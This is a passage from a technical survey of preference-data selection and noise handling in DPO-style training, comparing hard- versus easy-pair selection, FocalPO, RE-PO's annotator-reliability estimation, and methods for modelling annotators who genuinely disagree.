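The pairs that Qi and colleagues select are usually the kind that Selective DPO discards first. These pairs have a high validation loss, which means the model confidently ranks them against their labels. Qi and colleagues justify their choice by saying that pairs with a margin near zero are boundary cases, where the model is unsure and has most to learn. But a footnote explains that they sort by the signed margin, not its absolute size, so the most strongly misranked pairs come first. If the scoring model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, as models typically do, every selected pair is misranked and none is a boundary case.

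The papers justify their choices differently but use almost the same ranking, and their results conflict. Different scoring models probably don't explain the conflict. *Less is More* (2025) found that margins computed from 1B and 3B language models agreed closely with each other, though only weakly with those of a separate reward model.

A likelier explanation is that the second set of experiments barely tests the choice between easy and hard pairs. Qi and colleagues did not train on the easiest 10%. They cite Selective DPO's paper as the source of one baseline, but they describe that baseline as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, and it keeps 10% of the data instead of 50%. A random 10% also did nearly as well as the full dataset, and sometimes better, so the choice of pairs made little difference. The hardest pairs beat random ones by about one point, which is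 within the sampling error of a single 805-prompt test, although the lead appeared on all four datasets. But such a lead would be surprising if most of the labels on the hardest pairs had been wrong.

Hard pairs did not clearly help with reasoning either. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the Skywork dataset, accuracy on reasoning questions was 61% with the hardest tenth of the pairs, 63% with a random tenth and 84% with all of them.

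Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, distinguish pairs on which the language model is unsure from pairs whose label contradicts its preference. They score each pair by taking the absolute difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses and subtracting the absolute value of the language model's own margin. A high score means that the reward model rates the responses very differently while the language model's margin is small.

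In one of their examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. A score based on signed margins would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the pair would count as excellent training data. A score based on absolute margins is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, which is below average. When the researchers selected the top 10% of pairs by each score, GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often for the pairs selected by absolute margins. This suggests that uncertain pairs are a safer source of useful hard examples than strongly misranked ones.

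| Margin given by the scoring model | Gao, Li and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | dropped | chosen first | low priority |
| 0 | usually dropped | chosen after misranked pairs | high priority if the reward gap is large |
| +4 | kept | dropped | low priority |

Difficulty can also mean that the two responses are close in quality. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues) uses this definition and treats a reward model's scores as true, calling that model the oracle. Training on pairs with larger score gaps consistently produced better models, especially when the base model was small, and the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the whole dataset. Because the oracle's labels are correct by definition, easy pairs must have some advantage other than avoiding wrong labels.

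This supports the general argument for easier data, but it doesn't confirm that Selective DPO drops the right pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues compared pairs with low, medium and high validation loss and found that the reward gaps assigned by ArmoRM and GPT-4 overlapped heavily across the three groups. Two responses can differ greatly in quality and still be hard for a model to rank, as in the shirt-price example.

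Hard examples seem more useful in other kinds of training. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports that, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), training on the hardest prompts gave the largest gains, up to 47%. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model learns from good answers it can already produce occasionally. A DPO pair may instead show the model an answer it could never have written.

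### FocalPO's smaller adjustment

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, keep every pair but give less weight to those the model misranks. They cite an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects such pairs despite giving them the largest weights. FocalPO multiplies DPO's loss by a power of p = σ(m), the probability the model gives to the label:

−p^γ log p

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives a gradient weight of

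p^γ(1 − p)(1 + γ log p)

The researchers set γ to 0.05. They also tried the reverse approach, which stresses misranked pairs by multiplying the loss by 1 − p.

| Margin m | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Loss multiplied by 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |

The paper describes FocalPO's weight as highest near a margin of zero and says it shifts focus towards pairs the model already ranks correctly. At this setting, however, the formula peaks at about −2.2, and a pair at −4 still has more weight than a pair at 0. In the earlier example with 20% reversed labels, the reversed pairs would carry 90% of the total weight under FocalPO, compared with 93% under DPO. The weight does not reach zero until the margin falls to −20.

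Even so, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7% with FocalPO for Llama-3-8B, and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B. The Llama gain is large for such a small change in the weights. Giving misranked pairs more weight did worse than DPO, which is consistent with the Selective DPO results. But this reverse version made a stronger adjustment, with an exponent of 1, twenty times as large as FocalPO's. DPO also used its own official settings in this test, while the two variants shared a learning rate.

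### Do judges reward what easy pairs teach?

Most of the evidence for dropping hard pairs comes from automated judges of chat responses. The easiest Argilla examples mostly teach tone and clarity, which such judges can easily assess. The judge may also resemble the labeller, since GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for the final AlpacaEval 2 scores. The pairs with the lowest validation loss have labels that follow the dataset's most common patterns, so training on them alone could teach a model to score well with a similar judge.

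Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. Adjusting for length removes 27% of its gain over DPO for Mistral and 32% for Llama.

Mathematics gives a different picture, because the answers are either right or wrong. Selective DPO scored below DPO on GSM8K for all four models:

| Model | Before training | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
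| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

Mistral's collapse has two reported causes. Many of the discarded pairs involved mathematics, and the model often gave the right answer conversationally instead of in the format the test requires. Only the first reflects a loss of ability. When 60% of the pairs were kept instead of 50%, Mistral's score recovered to 28.6, and its average over six tests rose above DPO's (62.1 against 60.5). The best cut-off for chat was therefore too strict for mathematics.

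KTO's creators warned that it could underfit hard examples. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B models trained on UltraFeedback, KTO raised the GSM8K score from 38.8 to 46.6, while DPO lowered it to 31.8 and FocalPO to 33.0. But KTO scored below both on AlpacaEval 2.

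## Annotators who disagree with each other

The methods so far compare each label with a model's prediction and ignore who gave it. When a dataset records its annotators, developers can also take each annotator's reliability into account. RE-PO (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, a different method from ROPO) estimates this reliability during training and weights the annotator's labels accordingly. This makes sense if annotators differ mainly in how careful they are. If they also differ in what they prefer, RE-PO can wrongly rate a careful annotator with unusual preferences as unreliable.

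### How RE-PO estimates reliability

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It uses expectation-maximization (EM), a way of fitting a model when some of the facts it depends on are hidden, in this case whether each label is correct. EM starts from a guess, then alternates between estimating each annotator's reliability from the current judgments of the labels and using those reliabilities to judge the labels again.

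Let a be an annotator's reliability, the probability that one of their labels is correct, and let p = σ(m) be the probability the model gives to the label. The expectation step computes the probability c that this particular label is correct:

c = ap / [ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)]

The maximisation step trains the model on

cL(m) + (1 − c)L(−m)

where L is the DPO loss, and sets each annotator's reliability to the average c of their labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues run both steps on every batch and move each reliability a tenth of the way towards the batch average.

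The formula for c is easier to read as odds. The odds that a label is correct are the annotator's odds of being right multiplied by the model's odds for the label. If an annotator is right nine times in ten and the model gives their label a 10% chance, the odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, so c is 50%.

The loss is conservative DPO's with ε = 1 − c, except that c changes as the model learns. Its gradient weight is c − p:

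| Annotator's reliability a | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Even an annotator with a reliability of 0.95 gets only a quarter of DPO's weight when the label strongly contradicts the model's preference. FA-DPO would give the same weights at a flip probability of 1 − a, but RE-PO estimates that probability from the annotator's record instead of from features of the pair. The weight can turn negative in both methods, and in RE-PO this happens when reliability falls below 0.5.

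### One step on a disputed pair

Suppose two annotators label the shirt-price pair. The first has a reliability of 0.95 and picks the correct answer, £100. The second has a reliability of 0.6 and picks £96. The model assigns £100 only a 30% chance of being the better answer.

| Annotator's choice | Reliability | p | c | Weight, c − p | New reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0.950 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.944 |
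| £96 | 0.600 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.618 |

The net push towards £100 is 0.51, compared with 0.40 under plain DPO, so the model learns more from the pair. But the careful annotator's estimated reliability wrongly falls a little and the careless annotator's wrongly rises, because the model agrees with the careless one. Such errors average out over many labels only if the model is right more often than not.

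The two values of c also add up to more than 1, although the labels contradict each other, because RE-PO treats each label as a separate observation and doesn't use one annotator's choice as evidence about another's. If the pair has a single correct answer, combining the two labels with the model's preference gives £100 a probability of 84% and the second label 16%, instead of 78%.

### What the recovery theorem assumes

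Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones from any starting value between 0 and 1. At the true reliability, the average c equals the reliability, so the update leaves it unchanged. The likelihood of the annotator's labels is also strictly concave in a, so it has a single peak and no other value between 0 and 1 is stable.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences. The model's probabilities must also differ from 50% on at least some of each annotator's pairs, since a 50% prediction gives no evidence about whether a label is correct. The formula for c assumes that each annotator is equally likely to err on every pair, but real annotators err more on close calls.

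The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the model already matches the true preferences, but such a model wouldn't need the annotators. The *RE-PO* paper acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels, and it relies on starting from models that follow instructions well.

In a controlled test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on copies of UltraFeedback-derived pairs with different amounts of artificial noise. They treated agreement with GPT-4o's labels as an annotator's true reliability. RE-PO's reliability estimates closely followed this measure, both with one simulated annotator and with two, where only the second annotator's labels got worse. However, both simulated annotators started from the same labels and differed only in how much noise the researchers had added. The test therefore leaves out the hardest case,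 in which annotators have different tastes.

### Gains with one annotator and with 227

The headline claim of *RE-PO*, as published at ICLR 2026, is a gain of up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. The method can wrap around other losses, so Cao and colleagues also applied it to IPO and to SimPO and CPO, two objectives that need no reference model. These are the length-adjusted win rates:

| Model and objective | Standard | Label smoothing | With RE-PO |
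|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, IPO | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, CPO | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard objective every time, but simple label smoothing beat RE-PO twice. DPO with RE-PO also scored higher than robust DPO (28.1 and 37.3) and Hölder-DPO (30.1 and 39.3).

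These results don't show whether RE-PO can tell annotators apart, because the datasets don't record who gave each label. The researchers treated every label as the work of one virtual annotator. RE-PO then has a single error rate for the whole dataset, as robust DPO does, but learns it during training.

The largest gain also depends on the starting reliability. DPO with RE-PO scored 35.5 on Mistral-7B with a starting value of 0.9, but only 30.9 to 31.4 with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, which cuts the gain from 7.0 points to less than 3. According to the theorem, the starting value shouldn't matter in the long run, so the estimates may not have converged, or the 35.5 may be partly due to chance.

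The better test uses MultiPref, whose training data identifies 227 human annotators. RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama-3-8B. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge instead, the gains were 2.7 and 4.1 points. RE-PO's final reliability estimates were near 1 for most annotators but much lower for some, regardless of the starting value.

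Cao and colleagues describe the low-scoring annotators as noisy and say their labels are "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences". The same would be true of the labels of an annotator with consistent minority tastes.

### How a consistent person comes to look unreliable

Suppose every pair contrasts a short answer with a long one, and 60% of annotators always choose the short answer while the other 40% always choose the long one. Nobody makes a mistake, and a model trained on these labels learns a 60% preference for short answers.

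Each full update multiplies the odds that an annotator is reliable by two-thirds (0.4/0.6) for those who prefer long answers and by 1.5 for those who prefer short ones. If every annotator starts with a 0.9 probability of being reliable, that probability falls to 0.86 for the long-answer minority after one update and below 0.5 after six, even if the model's probability of preferring the short answer stays at 60%. From then on, RE-PO treats their choice of a long answer as evidence for the short one.

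While the model's preference for short answers stays at 60%, people in the minority can keep a high reliability if more than a third of their labels are on pairs where everyone agrees and they label those pairs correctly. But as the model becomes certain that short answers are better, a person's reliability approaches the share of their labels that match the model's. Someone who prefers long answers, and who judges half of their pairs by length, would then score 0.5, the same as someone clicking at random. Training would then ignore all their labels, including those on questions of fact.

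Asking people to label some pairs twice would help distinguish random clicking from firm preferences, because a person clicking at random repeats their choice half the time, while a person with a firm preference nearly always repeats it.

### Why people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same MultiPref data. Four people labeled each of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs. In 39% of the pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one felt strongly. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people labeled each of 12,000 pairs, the figure was 24%. Annotators had strong preferences in both directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and these disagreements are hard to dismiss as close calls.

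The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes to each. One pair could have several:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
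| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

MultiPref also has many disputes about refusals, including 20% where both responses refused in different ways. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator mistakes. The exact shares are uncertain because the three researchers who cross-checked the causes agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A difference in length between two disputed responses also doesn't prove that length caused the dispute. Still, the results make it risky to treat every dissenting label in this dataset as an error.

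Standard reward models score two responses almost as far apart when annotators strongly disagree about which is better as when they agree. In a model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between the two responses' rewards was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed and 0.86 when most called a tie. Training on every annotator's label instead of the combined one didn't fix the problem.

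Automated judges behave similarly. On MultiPref, a language-model judge picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where people agreed and 73.8% of those where they disagreed. Because AlpacaEval 2 also uses a single automated judge, RE-PO's gains on it can't show whether the resulting models serve people with minority preferences better or worse.

### Three ways to treat a 60–40 split

Suppose again that 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, and every prompt has one of each.

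| Treatment | What the model does | Users who get the length they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the minority as noise | always answers briefly | 60% |
| Learn the split and answer in proportion | answers briefly 60% of the time | 52% |
| Learn separate preferences | matches each user | 100% if it recognises every user |

Treating the minority's labels as noise misrepresents what people want, but the resulting model satisfies more people than one that gives each kind of answer in proportion to how many annotators prefer it. When annotators disagree about length, the proportional model chooses at random between long and short answers, so it often gives a long answer to someone who wants a short one.

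Plain DPO learns the split between annotators as a margin of 0.4, but the trained model doesn't answer in the same proportion. At β = 0.1, if the reference model is equally likely to produce either answer, the trained model answers briefly 98% of the time. Learning the split is useful because developers can see from the small margin that opinion is divided, and can then train the model to ask which length the user wants.

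Modeling preferences separately works best if the model can tell users apart. It has to identify them correctly more than 60% of the time to do better than always answering briefly. Training also requires records of who gave each label and enough labels from each person or group, and many public datasets have neither.

The percentages don't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. If the 60% only slightly prefer short answers but the 40% need the detail, always answering briefly could do more harm than good. The comparison labels would be the same if both groups cared equally.

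### What standard training does with hidden differences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little time but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

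A user's income is hidden context here because it affects the labels but is not given to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss combines preferences that differ because of hidden context by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs and a model that can give any response any score.

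Borda count differs from majority rule. With a rambling answer added to the earlier example, the 60% rank the answers, from best to worst, short, long, rambling, and the 40% rank them long, rambling, short.

| Answer | Beats short | Beats long | Beats rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Adding a response that everyone considers worse than the long answer has made the long answer score highest, although most people still prefer the short one. The outcome of training can therefore depend on which responses a developer includes in the comparisons.

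Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the long one, the long answer's average would drop to 40% and the short answer would win. Paid annotators may have little interest in doing this, but users who care how a chatbot behaves might lie this way.

A different loss can't fully solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. However, standard training does rank responses by average benefit when hidden differences amount to similar, independent noise on every response.

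### Predicting a range of opinions

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that response A beats response B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects how people judge the response.

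HH provides a natural test, because annotators labelled one half for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, and the combined data doesn't show the reward model which half a label came from. With the mean-and-deviation version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on both together. This drop shows that the method detected the hidden difference in instructions.

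They then asked whether reward models preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. A cautious version scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range:

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
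| Mean and deviation, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the cautious scoring, since both DPL models did worse than the standard one when judged by their averages. The researchers tested reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

DPL did less well on ordinary disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested how often a model gives a strongly disputed pair a higher disagreement score than an undisputed one, where guessing would score 50%. The mean-and-deviation version of DPL scored 55% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, but it predicted preferences about 10 points or more less accurately than a standard model. Their own version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly people preferred a response, scored 62% and 58% with no loss of accuracy.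 A model that predicted the spread of HelpSteer2's ratings reached 65%, while standard reward models scored below 50%. These detectors are accurate enough to help choose pairs for human review, but not to be the only basis for deciding which labels reflect real differences of opinion.

### Several criteria in one label

A label can also hide a conflict within one person's judgement. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in image generation, where people care about beauty, fine detail and how well a picture matches the prompt. Datasets usually record only an overall winner, so an image that is more beautiful but matches the prompt less well counts as better in every way.

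For example, suppose a model scores images by accuracy and beauty. The winner of one pair is more accurate but uglier, and the winner of another is more beautiful but less accurate. If the differences are equally large and the model can't yet rank either pair, the first label raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weight on beauty by the same amount, and the second does the reverse. The two updates cancel, although both labels may be sincere. A pair whose winner is better on both criteria raises both weights.

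Semi-DPO first trains a model on the pairs where the criteria agree. It treats the other pairs as unlabelled and uses the model to relabel them for further training. The Semi-DPO paper reports state-of-the-art results without extra human annotation.

This avoids contradictory updates, but it discards the labels that show how people trade one criterion against another. A model can't learn how much accuracy to give up for beauty from pairs where one image is better on every criterion, so the new labels reflect whatever balance it happened to learn from those pairs. Recording a separate label for each criterion would keep that information but cost more.

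### Is majority rule fair?

Majority rule is easy to defend when annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes. If each annotator independently errs 11% of the time, the majority of three is wrong only about 3% of the time. Majority rule also makes sense when a chatbot must give everyone the same answer and people care equally about which answer it gives. Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's tendency to move towards the majority's answer as an advantage over DPO.

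When annotators differ in taste, the same arithmetic works against the minority. If 40% of people prefer long answers, a majority vote picks the long answer 35% of the time with three annotators and about 2% of the time with 101. Collecting more labels per prompt therefore makes the minority's view almost disappear from the data, and the same people may be outvoted on every prompt where their taste matters.

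Giving more weight to strong feelings would help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". This weighting would also reward exaggeration. Cautious scoring similarly gives any group that strongly dislikes a response something close to a veto, which is useful for preventing jailbreaks but could make a chatbot bland on subjects where opinions differ harmlessly.

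Developers can instead choose a fixed rule for disputed cases, such as asking for clarification when a prompt has several readings, or refusing whenever some users think the model should. Such rules at least make the choice explicit, but current benchmarks can penalise them. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In the 21 that involved disputes over whether to refuse, the automated judge always preferred the response that complied.
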